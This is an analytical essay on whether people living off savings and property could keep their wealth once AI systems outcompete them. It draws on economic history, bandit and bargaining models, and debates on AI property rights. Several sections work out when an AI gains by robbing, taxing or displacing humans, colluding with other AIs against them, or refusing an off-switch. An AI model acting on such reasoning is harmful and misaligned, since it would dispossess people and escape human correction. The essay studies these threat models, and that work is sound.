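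How much hardship this would cause depends on how much people spend on such things. Suppose a household's budget grows in line with its wealth, and at first 10 per cent of it goes on land and energy, including what is needed to produce its food. With a 1 per cent leak, buying the same amount would take 27 per cent of the budget after 100 rounds and all of it after 229. With a 5 per cent leak, it would take the whole budget after 45 rounds. People who already own the land they live on are safer, since they don't have to buy it again at the new price.

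Living on capital can also shrink the owner's share of the world's wealth. Suppose the couple's fund earned 10 per cent a year in an economy growing at 10 per cent, and they spent 4 per cent of it each year. After a century the fund would be 339 times larger, but its share of the world's wealth would have fallen to 2.5 per cent of what it was. To maintain their share while spending that much, they would have to earn 14 per cent a year.

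### What happened to the British aristocracy

In the 1870s British landowners must have looked about as secure as anyone living off property could be. An official 1873 survey showed that fewer than 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the United Kingdom, according to a book review in The Spectator (1963). The historian Eric Jones notes that estates of more than 10,000 acres covered a quarter of England.

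Then American wheat and refrigerated food from abroad brought down farm prices. The historian David Grigg found that the average farm rent per acre fell by 29 per cent between 1877 and 1901. *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (2023) reports that farmland lost almost two thirds of its value by the early 20th century. Capital had moved elsewhere, as in Millidge's first reason, without any theft or change in the law. Many historians have treated the farm depression as the start of the aristocracy's economic decline.

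However, the families' other wealth did not fall with the land. Bond and Morton (2022), in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, used all the available probate grants for hereditary peers and found no decline in wealth during the depression, either in real terms or relative to the wider economy. The untitled gentry's wealth also held up. Rothery, in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, studied 250 landowners from Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire, who left an average of around £78,000 each. Rothery attributes their resilience to moving out of land and into safer investments.

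Changes in the law made this easier. Many estates were in family settlements, which preserved the land for later generations and limited what the living owner could do with it. Acts of 1882 and 1890 let that owner sell the land and reinvest the proceeds, though the money still belonged to the settlement. Millidge's first two reasons therefore look weaker here than one might expect. Landed families managed to buy into the new economy, although many had started before the depression forced them to.

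These studies may make the families look more resilient than they were, because they mostly measure property outside the settlements. Probate records left out settled property until 1926, and the studies of peers exclude it throughout. For 12 of Rothery's landowners who died after 1926, the records show both settled and unsettled property, and 82 per cent of their combined wealth was settled. There is good evidence that landed families had plenty of other money, but it can't show how much they lost on their land.

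The political losses are easier to see. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 20 per cent by 1910, 40 per cent in 1920 and 80 per cent by 1950. *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* finds a drop of nearly £10 million, in 2018 prices, in the average fortune left by peers who took their titles after the rate doubled in 1920. Cummins found that wealth also shifted away from the rich in general, with the top 1 per cent's share in England falling from 73 to 20 per cent over the century to 1992. After allowing for that general fall, the 2023 study finds no remaining link between farmland prices and peers' fortunes.

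Some of the decline was probably only on paper, because high taxes gave families a good reason to hide their wealth. Bond and Morton cite an estimate by Cummins that trusts and other ways of hiding wealth account for 20 to 32 per cent of the recorded decline among the richest Britons up to 1992.

Land sales had both economic and political causes. Rothery repeats the usual estimate that about 6 million acres changed hands between 1910 and 1921. According to *England Changing Hands*, *The Estates Gazette* announced in 1921 that a quarter of England and Wales had been sold in four years. Historians still argue about these figures. Fear of higher taxes may have pushed some owners to sell, but good prices also tempted them. Most of the gentry's estates went to their tenant farmers. Rothery tentatively suggests that sales help to explain why gentry who died in the 1910s left such large personal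 fortunes. A family that sold its farms at a high price and bought shares lost its power over its tenants, but it did not become poor.

The fortunes eventually shrank a good deal, then partly recovered. Peers' average wealth fell from more than £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the 20th century to about £5 million later, according to an article in The Conversation. Between the wars, rich businessmen with new titles raised the average, which hid some of the older families' losses. Bond and Morton found that peers' average wealth has returned to Victorian levels in real terms since the 1980s, but not relative to the rest of the economy. The historian Douglas Sutherland found that all 26 ducal estates shrank between 1877 and 1966, but only four disappeared.

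The British record supports Millidge's claim that old owners lose their share better than it supports competition as the mechanism, since taxes seem to have done more to shrink the fortunes. It also shows that a much smaller share can still provide a very comfortable living. But this was a fairly easy test of whether owners can keep their wealth, because the landowners were as clever as the industrialists, could buy railway shares on much the same terms as anyone else, and had seats in Parliament's upper house. Even with those seats, they failed to stop the taxes. Human owners competing with AI investors might have none of these advantages.

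### Would AIs end up with the capital?

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* takes nearly the opposite view from Millidge about who would gain. It argues that newcomers get rich today because talent is scarce and money often can't buy it. For example, Jeff Bezos started the space company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX was founded, and it had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still beat it easily. With AI, an investor could copy the best engineer as many times as the available computers allowed, without having to offer the copies a stake in the company. Investment funds could start hundreds of AI-run firms without looking for human founders. People who had a lot of capital when AI replaced labour would then have a permanent advantage over those who did not.

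This is a good answer to much of Millidge's case. Founders capture so much of the value they create because there are few of them, and AI founders would be plentiful. But the answer holds only if the copies work for whoever owns the computers. If an AI founder could keep its profits, the value would go to the AI rather than to those owners.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, makes a similar objection to Trammell and Patel. Mowshowitz accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises but finds the premises absurd, seeing no reason why humans would go on holding most of the capital, or make sensible decisions about it, in a world of much more capable minds. Mowshowitz argues that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to AIs that someone has instructed to seek them. But forbidding AIs to own anything would make it hard for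 them to do business.

Trammell and Patel's own reasoning supports this objection. They expect wealth to pass to whoever saves the most, and predict that charitable trusts that spend slowly will own more and more. An AI system has to pay for chips and electricity, but it has no children or retirement to pay for, so it could save even more than a trust. Ruth and Daniel lose nearly all of their share within a century by spending 4 per cent a year, while an AI that earned the same return and reinvested all of it would keep its share.

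How much this matters to the couple depends on who receives the profits. A fund run entirely by AI could outgrow every human investor and still pay dividends to people, if people owned it. If the AI owned itself, the couple would have only their own savings, which might still buy far more than they do today. Mowshowitz would gladly let others own whole galaxies in return for a thousand times today's wealth and an end to ageing, as long as the arrangement was stable. But Mowshowitz doubts it would be, and expects that AIs would eventually coordinate to take humans' wealth if humans did not lose it fast enough in the market.

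## When does a stronger agent gain more by taking than by trading?

An AI that could empty Ruth and Daniel's fund would not always gain by doing so. Punishment might deter it, or it might get more in the long run by taking a little each year. Thompson (2025) uses a model to work out when such reasons are strong enough to restrain an AI that cares nothing for human welfare. The AI's goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc, which it must buy or steal from humans. The model has four cases, each with less protection for humans than the one before.

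### Theft that humans can punish

In the first case, a human government can still punish the AI, perhaps by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI's best outcome is to steal and get away with it, its second best is to trade, and its worst is to steal and be punished. Once it has stolen, humans will act only if the theft hurts them more than recovering the zinc and imposing the penalty would. The AI can work this out beforehand, so it trades only if the threat is believable.

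This protects large holdings better than small ones. If it costs £20,000 to sue an AI company, the couple would sue over their £90,000 fund but not over a single £400 charge. Thompson accepts this and points out that every society tolerates some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. A real government has more reason to act than the one in the model, which faces only one theft. Spending £20,000 on a £400 case may be worthwhile if it deters thousands of other thefts.

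### Humans who can leave

In the second case, no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. Each AI can rob the people in its own area but not the other AIs. Every year, the AI now chooses whether to steal everything or take so little that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people move what production they can to a rival's area and never come back.

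Let S be what the AI gets this year by taking everything, T what it gets each year by skimming, and s what it still gets each year after people have left. Thompson assumes that S > T > s. The AI's choice also depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a gain next year relative to the same gain now. If δ is 0.9, the AI values 100 tonnes of zinc next year as much as 90 tonnes today.

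Skimming for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now and s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore does at least as well by skimming if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose the AI can either skim 30 tonnes of zinc a year from a mining town or steal 100 tonnes now. If it steals, people leave, and it gets only 5 tonnes a year afterwards. The AI skims if it values next year's zinc at about 74 per cent or more of this year's, since (100 − 30)/(100 − 5) ≈ 0.74, and steals if it is less patient.

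By holding back, the AI gives up 70 tonnes now and gets 25 tonnes more in every later year, a return of about 36 per cent a year. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough to hold back, because it could be backed up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future.

But a long-lived AI might still be impatient. If it could invest what it stole at 39 per cent a year, it would do better to steal, unless the amount it could skim was growing too. Returns that high would let Ruth and Daniel live without her wage, but they would make it more tempting to rob them too. The AI would also steal if it thought it had more than a 26 per cent chance each year of losing the town to a rival or a newer model, even if it valued next year's zinc as much as this year's.

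The threat to leave works only for what people can take with them. Ruth could keep books in a rival's area, but the garage would have to stay. Olson cites an anthropologist's finding that the earliest states arose mainly on farmland surrounded by desert, mountains or sea, where defeated tribes had nowhere else to go.

Competition between AIs also helps people only if each AI has an area to itself. If ten AIs could all take from the same town, each would expect the others to take whatever it left, and would have little reason to hold back. Olson found a similar problem with lobby groups. A group that earns 1 per cent of a country's income bears only 1 per cent of any damage to the economy, so it gains by taking more until the damage is a hundred times what it gets.

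### A ruler without rivals

In the third case people have nowhere to go, because one AI dominates or the AIs collude. The AI can still choose to tax them instead of taking everything. The formula is the same as before, but s is low for a different reason. People who have lost everything see little point in mining zinc that the AI will take again. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would feed them, educate them and give them medical care as long as this raised their output enough.

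This reasoning comes from Olson's account of the bandit who settles down, which also indicates how high the tax would be. The ruler raises the rate until a further rise would discourage so much work that he would collect less. According to Olson, the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected as much as they could. Such a ruler still pays for roads and policing if they raise incomes enough. If he takes a third of all income, he will spend another pound on them as long as it adds at least three pounds to what people earn.

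A democratic majority would tax less than an autocrat, because its members also earn wages and profits, which fall when taxes are too high. In Olson's example, the last dollar of tax at the autocrat's best rate lowers national income by three dollars. The autocrat loses one of those three dollars, so he breaks even. A majority that earned a third of the country's income would lose two dollars to gain one. An AI whose only interest in humans was what it could take from them would be in the autocrat's position.

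The autocrat also needs to expect a long reign. Olson argued that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any convenient asset that is worth more than a year's tax on it. The couple's fund brings in £3,600 a year, so a ruler who took half of that would need 50 years to collect as much as the fund is worth today.

Thompson suggests that the AI might limit itself, for example with a fixed tax schedule, so that people feel safe enough to produce more. Olson gives a good reason to doubt that this would work, since nobody can fully trust a promise from a ruler who can overrule every court. He wrote that history contains no long, unbroken series of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts.

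In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that real stationary bandits, such as Stalin and Mao, did not behave like profit-maximisers. This may be less of a problem for Thompson, who argues that an AI would look for the most efficient way to reach its goal, whatever the goal was. An AI might well be a more calculating bandit than Stalin, but that would protect people only if it had a use for what they produced.

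### Payment in advance

In the fourth case the AI meets people only once, so it has no future income from them to protect. This time the people move first. If they mine a lot of zinc, the AI takes all of it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is hardly anything to steal, and the AI can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will mine later.

The AI pays if its discount factor for the wait is at least I/E, where E is the value to it of trading and I is the value to it of ignoring the people and doing something else. If trading is worth 40 and ignoring them is worth 30, the discount factor must be at least 0.75. The people then deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI will come back and take what little they have.

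*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) studies west central Africa in the second half of the 19th century, when caravans of typically 70 or 80 people travelled to inland villages to get ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. The caravans usually had better weapons than the villagers and could escape to the coast after a raid. The villagers protected themselves by keeping little in stock. They left the rubber in the forest and the elephants alive until a trader had paid, often with goods the villagers would soon use up, such as tobacco and alcohol. Traders sometimes waited years for delivery. A trader who had paid in advance also had a reason to protect the villagers from other caravans.

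Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of only about 20 European travellers, but the timing supports the explanation. Such credit rarely appears in records from the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade, but it appears often after Portugal banned slave trading in Angola in 1836 and abolished slavery there in 1858. Villagers could leave rubber uncollected, but they couldn't hide people in the same way. Villages whose wealth was mostly slaves and livestock therefore charged caravans a tribute before trading, and the payments from peaceful caravans helped make up for robberies by others.

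Like the villagers, Ruth can withhold her work as long as someone wants it, by refusing to keep the books until she is paid. She can't withhold the fund or the garage, because they already exist and could be taken. Advance payment therefore protects workers much better than people who live on what they own. If wages collapsed and most people had to live on what they owned, they would have much less to withhold.

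### When the AI can use the land better itself

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. But the model also assumes that the AI always gets less after ruining people than it could get by taxing them (s < T). Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that the AI would have better uses for its time than work such as mining zinc.

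Even with a comparative advantage in cooking, Ruth had to work more than 31 hours to earn a day's meals when machine time cost 60p an hour. An AI that took all her earnings and fed her would lose money.

The AI might also have its own use for the land and energy that keep people alive. Thompson does not work through this case, but the algebra extends to it easily. Compared with taxing people, taking everything gives the AI an extra gain of

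(S − T) + (s − T) × δ/(1 − δ).

The first part is the extra gain in the first year, which is positive because S is larger than T. The second part covers all later years. If s is smaller than T, the second part is a loss, and a patient AI gives that loss enough weight to hold back from taking. If s is larger than T, both parts are gains, so the AI does better by taking everything, whatever its discount factor.

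With S at 100 and T at 30, the AI's reason to hold back gets weaker as s rises.

| What the AI gets each year after taking everything (s) | Yearly return on holding back | Lowest discount factor at which it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 per cent | 0.74 |
| 20 | 14 per cent | 0.88 |
| 28 | 3 per cent | 0.97 |
| 30 or more | None | None |

For much of what rentiers own, s is already larger than T. The couple's fund pays £3,600 a year whoever owns it. An AI would get £1,800 a year by taxing half of this income, or all £3,600 by seizing the fund. Seizing it might frighten other people out of saving, which Olson thought would restrain a far-sighted ruler. But this matters only while the economy needs human savings, and it would no longer need them past the point that Edhan and Hellman call breakaway.

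Patience can also make an AI more dangerous to people, even though a long life made Thompson's AI safer for zinc miners. Suppose a town has nothing worth looting but yields 30 a year in tax. The AI could clear the town and build solar panels there, at a net cost of 20 in the first year, and then get 40 a year from them. Compared with taxing the town, it would be 50 worse off in the first year and 10 better off in every later year, a return of 20 per cent. An AI with a discount factor below 0.83 would keep taxing the town, while a more patient one would clear it.

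An AI would have much less reason to take people's land if it could build the same panels in an empty desert. The danger becomes serious once the AI economy runs short of good sites, or if people live on the best ones.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal, and if its activities harmed people, they might pay it to limit the damage. But an AI that needed no human labour could still want human land, and people could then offer it only property that it could take anyway. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own food to justify guarding him. People who produced no surplus might be safe from predation for the same reason, but an AI could still clear them off their land.

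### Efficiency in the jungle

Economists usually study voluntary exchange and ignore power, as Richter and Rubinstein (2024) observe in a chapter on a model where the strong take what they want. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) introduced the model. Robbery in it wastes nothing, so an intelligent agent would not avoid it for being wasteful.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has without any loss to itself. The strongest agent takes the goods it likes best, up to the limit of what it can consume. Each weaker agent, in order of strength, then chooses from what is left. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the result is efficient in the usual economic sense, meaning that no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. A weaker agent could gain only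 by getting goods that a stronger agent wants to keep.

Suppose an AI shares 100 acres of land with a couple, Ruth and Daniel. The AI can use 60, and Ruth and Daniel can use 30 each. The AI takes 60 and the couple divide the other 40, which is efficient. If the AI can use all 100 acres, it takes them all and the couple get nothing, which is also efficient.

Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without a limit on consumption the strongest agent would get everything. They defend the limit by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. That assumption is reasonable for people, but Omohundro's chess robot could always use more computing power.

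The efficiency result also depends on the model's details. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) finds that slightly weaker assumptions allow other outcomes. Piccione adds that if the strongest agent decides how to produce goods, it may waste resources that weaker agents need. Neither qualification guarantees the weak a share. Rubinstein calls his paper with Piccione a rhetorical exercise and does not recommend the jungle. He says that when everyone knows who is stronger, the weaker side may hand over its goods without a fight.

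### The cost of fighting

Taking things by force is usually harmful or risky for the taker, and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks this would do a lot to protect humans. He points out that billionaires pay their workers and that some countries with almost no army go uninvaded. He attributes this less to kindness than to the fact that war usually leaves both sides worse off than a compromise would. An AI that planned to seize the world would risk defeat, and each ally it recruited would make exposure more likely, while it could get very rich by lawful means. Barnett argues only that clever AIs would not automatically turn to violence, and he does not claim that humans would keep all their wealth or control.

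In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein analyses the same trade-off with a standard bargaining model. Two sides dispute a pot of resources, and fighting destroys a share d of it. If the AI would win a war with probability p, it can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and humans (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to less than the whole pot, so some peaceful division is always better for both.

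How a peaceful deal divides the pot depends heavily on who would win a war. If the odds are even and war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot, each side expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives humans between 40 and 60 per cent. If the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 2 per cent, the AI expects about 97 per cent from fighting and humans expect about 1 per cent, so a peaceful deal would leave humans with between 1 and 3 per cent. Even if Barnett is right that war is wasteful, humans could still lose nearly everything in a deal they had no power to refuse.

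The losses from conflict also shrink as the gap in power widens. They approach zero when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, leaving that side little reason to bargain, so Goldstein limits the analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power. *AGI & War*, a reply to the economist Garett Jones, who makes an argument similar to Barnett's, gives another reason why these losses might shrink. Most of the value of production now goes to human workers, so a war destroys much of what makes a country worth having. That would no longer be true if AI did the work.

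Barnett replies that as humans become easier to defeat, there is also less to gain from defeating them. The bargaining model partly supports this. If the AIs were certain to win, they would gain from a war only if humans owned a larger share of all wealth than the war would destroy. If dilution had reduced the human share to 1 per cent, winning a war that destroyed 2 per cent of all wealth would leave the AIs poorer, but winning one that destroyed 0.1 per cent would leave them richer. Dilution could therefore make people safer from looting if their share of wealth shrank faster than the share a war would destroy.

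People might be able to keep that cost high even after their work had lost its value. Barnett notes that if capital were scarce, counterattacks on factories would be very expensive for the attacker. People who could no longer gain anything by striking might still be able to cut power lines. But this threat also weakens as AI systems get better at preventing such sabotage.

A deal that both sides prefer to war can also fail because they don't trust each other to keep it. Goldstein argues that this is especially likely if AI keeps getting stronger, since the AI could demand better terms later. Humans who expected this might attack while they still had a chance of winning, and an AI that expected the attack might strike first. Some disputes are particularly hard to settle because a concession would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later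 negotiation, as would humans who let an AI improve itself.

Taking from humans may have one downside that does not shrink as humans get weaker, because other AIs might see the theft as a threat to their own property.

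## Would AIs respect human property to protect their own?

Robin Hanson, the economist who expects AIs to need shared law among themselves, set out this idea in 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He compared people living among far more capable robots to someone who has to retire abroad and must choose a country. Retirees have little to sell, so it hardly matters whether the locals value their skills. They want low prices, people they like and neighbours who won't rob them. Few would choose a country by how its people answer surveys about their values.

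Hanson was responding to two dozen experts at a workshop, most of whom had agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought it mattered more that robots and people lived under the same law. If robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves, he argued, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" for a long time, whatever the robots wanted.

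### Why people don't rob the retired

Commenters asked what would stop the robots from killing everyone. Hanson answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, quoting his own 1994 essay. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next week's victims. In the same way, everyone else could agree to take the savings of pensioners like Daniel. Organising this would take effort, and doing it once would make it easier to rob another small group, so each of them would have more to fear. The victims would also resist. A group with friends, customers and relatives everywhere would hear about the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest robbing someone else.

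Perhaps people leave pensioners alone simply because they care about them. Hanson reports in *Retiring Humans* that many of the 70 or so retired people who heard him speak on the subject thought so. If they were right, we could learn little from the comparison about AIs, which may not care about anyone. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *might law save us from uncaring ai*, argues that law can protect people without empathy. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must win over most of the powerful before word gets out. Everyone they approach has a reason to report them, since even keeping quiet may bring punishment.

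This is hard to test, because every society so far has consisted mostly of people with some empathy. The essay proposes looking at groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities, and suggests that law probably still leaves them much better off than they would be without it. This is only partly right, because convicted thieves usually keep their houses, but governments have singled out hated minorities and taken nearly everything they had.

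### A small risk repeated many times

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* applies the argument to "ems", software copies of human brains that would do almost all the work while humans lived on their investments. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that ems would think fast enough to live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure in any human year would be about 40 per cent.

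That figure implies about 100 generations a year. Hanson's (2016) *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* describes a typical em as running roughly a thousand times faster than a human. If a generation lasts 30 em years, a human year would contain about 33 generations. The chance of a seizure would then be 15 per cent in the first year and 57 per cent within five years. Caplan's point still holds at this lower rate, because an arrangement that lasted for centuries in em time could end within months for Ruth and Daniel.

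Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the em era, which might last a year or two. Caplan answered that this did not address the arithmetic, and asked where the arithmetic was wrong.

One possible answer is that the chance of robbery need not stay the same. If it halved with each generation, the total would never exceed 1 per cent. A lot therefore depends on whether robbing humans becomes more or less tempting over time. Caplan did not expect ems to rob anyone, but only because he thought people would choose the most docile minds to copy.

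Hanson also thought that humans would have allies among retired ems. After a century or two of subjective working time, ems would become too inflexible to compete with younger minds and could retire and run more slowly. Wars and revolutions among the fast ems would threaten retirees and humans equally, so both groups would want stability.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi makes the argument at greater length in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the AI company that Matthew Barnett co-founded. Assadi's version is meant to work even if AIs have no use for human labour, whereas Salib and Goldstein's argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* relies on humans and AIs gaining from trade with each other.

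Owning a house lets someone sleep there every night without searching for an empty bed, and owning a restaurant gives someone a reason to keep the floors clean, because the profit will be theirs. Assadi calls secure property a focal point, meaning an arrangement that each person keeps to because they expect others to do so. It doesn't depend on people liking each other or being equally strong.

Assadi also doesn't think respect for property depends on human instinct. Hunter-gatherers typically made good hunters share their kills, and mocked, shunned or even killed those who refused. If people learned to respect large private fortunes only when their economies came to need it, AIs could learn to do so for the same reason.

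Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose property he values at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a war. Dividing up the property would give each of their residents about $3,000. Assadi thinks the states hold back partly because their residents care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone would wonder who was next. People who expected to lose their savings and businesses would stop working and investing, and there would be less to buy with the $3,000.

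Assadi cites Russia between 1918 and 1921 as an example of how bad this can get. Under the policy of War Communism, the Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. On AXRP, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their people. The seizures were not the only cause of the collapse, because Russia was also fighting a civil war after losing millions of people in the First World War.

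The example of War Communism also applies better to robbing workers than to robbing people who live on what they own. A peasant who expects to lose the harvest will plant less, but the couple's fund would earn just as much no matter who held it. Daniel Filan made a similar objection in the AXRP interview. He suggested that if AIs did all the useful work, they could exclude only those who produced nothing, and everyone else would have no reason to stop working.

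Assadi answered by imagining three kinds of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. The A AIs still have jobs, but better models will one day make them as useless as humans, and they will then have to live on their savings. Under a rule that let workers rob those without work, any AI that later lost its job could be robbed too. On this argument, humans would be safe because they would be only the first of many to become obsolete.

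The strongest AIs might never expect to be robbed in turn. Filan imagined that they made up 60 per cent of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40 per cent. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might respond to the robbery of humans with a general strike, or at least demand higher wages for the extra risk. Filan pointed out that the strong AIs could then destroy the weak ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weak AIs could destroy them first and leave nothing to steal. Small models may also be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, in which case the strong AIs would have to rebuild them.

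### How much fear it would take

Hanson and Assadi don't say how strong the fear of being next has to be, but we can calculate it for a simple case. Suppose humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, AIs own the rest, and the AIs would divide whatever they took from humans in proportion to what each already had. An AI with £100 would end up with about £101 if they took everything. But if the robbery also added a 1 per cent risk that the AI would later lose everything, its expected wealth would fall back to £100. An AI that cared only about its expected wealth would refuse to take part if the risk were any higher.

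If humans own half of all wealth, the same AI would double its money, and it would take a risk of more than 50 per cent to put it off. In general, let h be the human share of all wealth and q the added risk of losing everything. Taking part multiplies the AI's wealth by 1/(1 − h), and the AI keeps that wealth with probability 1 − q. It therefore does worse by taking part if

(1 − q)/(1 − h) < 1, or more simply, q > h.

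Robbing humans is therefore most tempting while they still own most of the world's wealth. Here, a shrinking share makes human owners safer, as it can when fighting is costly. This is also a reply to Caplan, because the chance of a seizure could fall from one generation to the next as that share shrank.

An AI that owns no property cannot be restrained by the fear of losing it. No AI owns property today, and this lack of restraint is one of Assadi's main reasons for wanting AIs to own some. The order of events also matters, because AI is advancing much faster than the law on what it can own. If AIs became able to seize human property before they owned much themselves, humans would still own close to 100 per cent of all property.

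An AI would be easier to deter from robbing humans if it disliked risk or expected a robbery to frighten investors. Suppose humans owned 1 per cent of all property and AIs took it. If the resulting panic cut the value of all property by 2 per cent, a fall that share prices can suffer in one bad day, the AIs would end up poorer even if nobody ever robbed them.

Delay, by contrast, weakens deterrence. If an AI lives on the income from its wealth and has an annual discount factor of 0.9, losing everything in 20 years is only 12 per cent as bad as losing it now, since 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12. The AI is then deterred only if q × 0.12 is greater than h.

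| Human share of all wealth | What an AI with £100 would have after the robbery | Risk that would deter it, if the loss came at once | If the loss came after 3 years | If the loss came after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | £101 | 1 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 10 per cent | £111 | 10 per cent | 14 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 50 per cent | £200 | 50 per cent | 69 per cent | None |

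Rapid progress in AI should therefore make the fear stronger, because an AI that expects a newer model to replace it in three years has good reason to care how others treat owners who no longer work. But it also brings more generations of AI each year, and each has a chance to break the rule. Filan raised this worry with Assadi, using the same 0.5 per cent figure as Caplan, and added that after the first robbery the other AIs would have less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and hoped that AIs would police one another to protect the system.

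The fear of a precedent also protects humans mainly against open seizure. It would be much less likely to stop an AI from tricking Daniel out of his savings, since one more fraud would hardly make other AIs fear for their own property. Swindlers already target pensioners, even though pensioners live under the same law as everyone else.

### Leaving out only the humans

All of this assumes that AIs would see robbing humans as a threat to themselves. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that they would not. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen, you wouldn't conclude that the farmer was a thief who might rob you next. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours without contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would much prefer this to pretending that slow, stupid primates owned almost everything on Earth.

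Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board with the options written on it. They don't claim to know when or how this arrangement would end, but they are confident that the humans would come to hold nearly all the power.

The idea that property rules cover only rough equals goes back at least to the 18th century, when Hume argued that such rules exist only because people need them in their dealings with one another. *Hume on Resentment* explains that Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to resist. He thought our dealings with them could not be called society, because society requires some degree of equality.

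Assadi thinks people don't trade with animals mainly because animals can't understand an offer. He borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace: ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, if we could talk to them. Filan objected that animals seem to understand "don't kill me" well enough, and people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't follow that rule themselves, and that most people have never imagined that something more powerful might one day judge them by how they treated animals. AIs, he argued, will know that more capable AIs are coming.

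The hen is also a poor comparison because no law the farmer relies on ever made her the owner of the eggs, whereas Ruth and Daniel are already named in the registers and accounts that AIs would use to record their own property. The mice are a closer match, since they legally own the city. But nobody else in that city expects to end up like the mice, while an AI might well expect to become an owner with nothing useful to do.

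The disagreement is largely about how AIs would classify people. Robbing humans would set a frightening precedent if AIs saw them as the first of many owners who no longer work, but not if AIs saw them only as humans, since no AI will ever become one. Hanson acknowledged in *The Age of Em* that people expect to retire one day, while ems don't expect to become human. He hoped that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways, and that this would be enough to protect humans.

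Robbing a group is safer for the robbers when a clear line separates the victims from everyone else. *might law save us from uncaring ai* warns that AIs might rob humans and see that as a good place to stop, since no other group would be as obvious a target. A society can draw such a line and keep to it, as the United States did for generations when it protected white citizens' property while treating enslaved people as property. The essay favors a world with many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures, where the line would be harder to see. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson similarly suggested that people make less of the distinction between "them" and "us".

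A law could target human property without mentioning humans. For example, a very heavy tax on farmland and houses would fall almost entirely on people, because AIs don't need food or housing. The tax would be legal, and an AI that owned data centres would have little reason to fear it.

An AI could also avoid becoming an idle owner. If it cared about its goals more than its own survival, it could give its money to a newer model with the same goals. Or its makers might keep upgrading it, which Filan thought would be easier than upgrading a human brain. Assadi asked why people could not have upgrades too, but his argument doesn't rely on their having them.

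### When robbers can stop

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models a similar problem among rulers who cannot make binding promises. A group can take over if it is stronger than anyone who might oppose it, but it lasts only if no smaller group inside it could then take over from the rest. An earlier version, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), found that under majority rule a group of three can last but a group of two generally can't, because the stronger member would have a majority of their combined power and could throw the other out.

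Suppose humans have 20 units of power and two AIs have 30 and 40. The AIs could easily rob the humans together, but the stronger AI would then be free to rob the weaker one. The weaker AI should therefore side with the humans for fear of being next, and all three keep their property.

Now suppose humans have only 5 units and three AIs have 30, 40 and 50. The AIs can rob the humans without going on to rob each other. None of them is stronger than the other two combined, and each knows that if any two turned on the third, the weaker of those two would be the next victim. Humans are no longer strong enough to be useful as allies. So the fear of being next might stop AIs from attacking each other without protecting humans.

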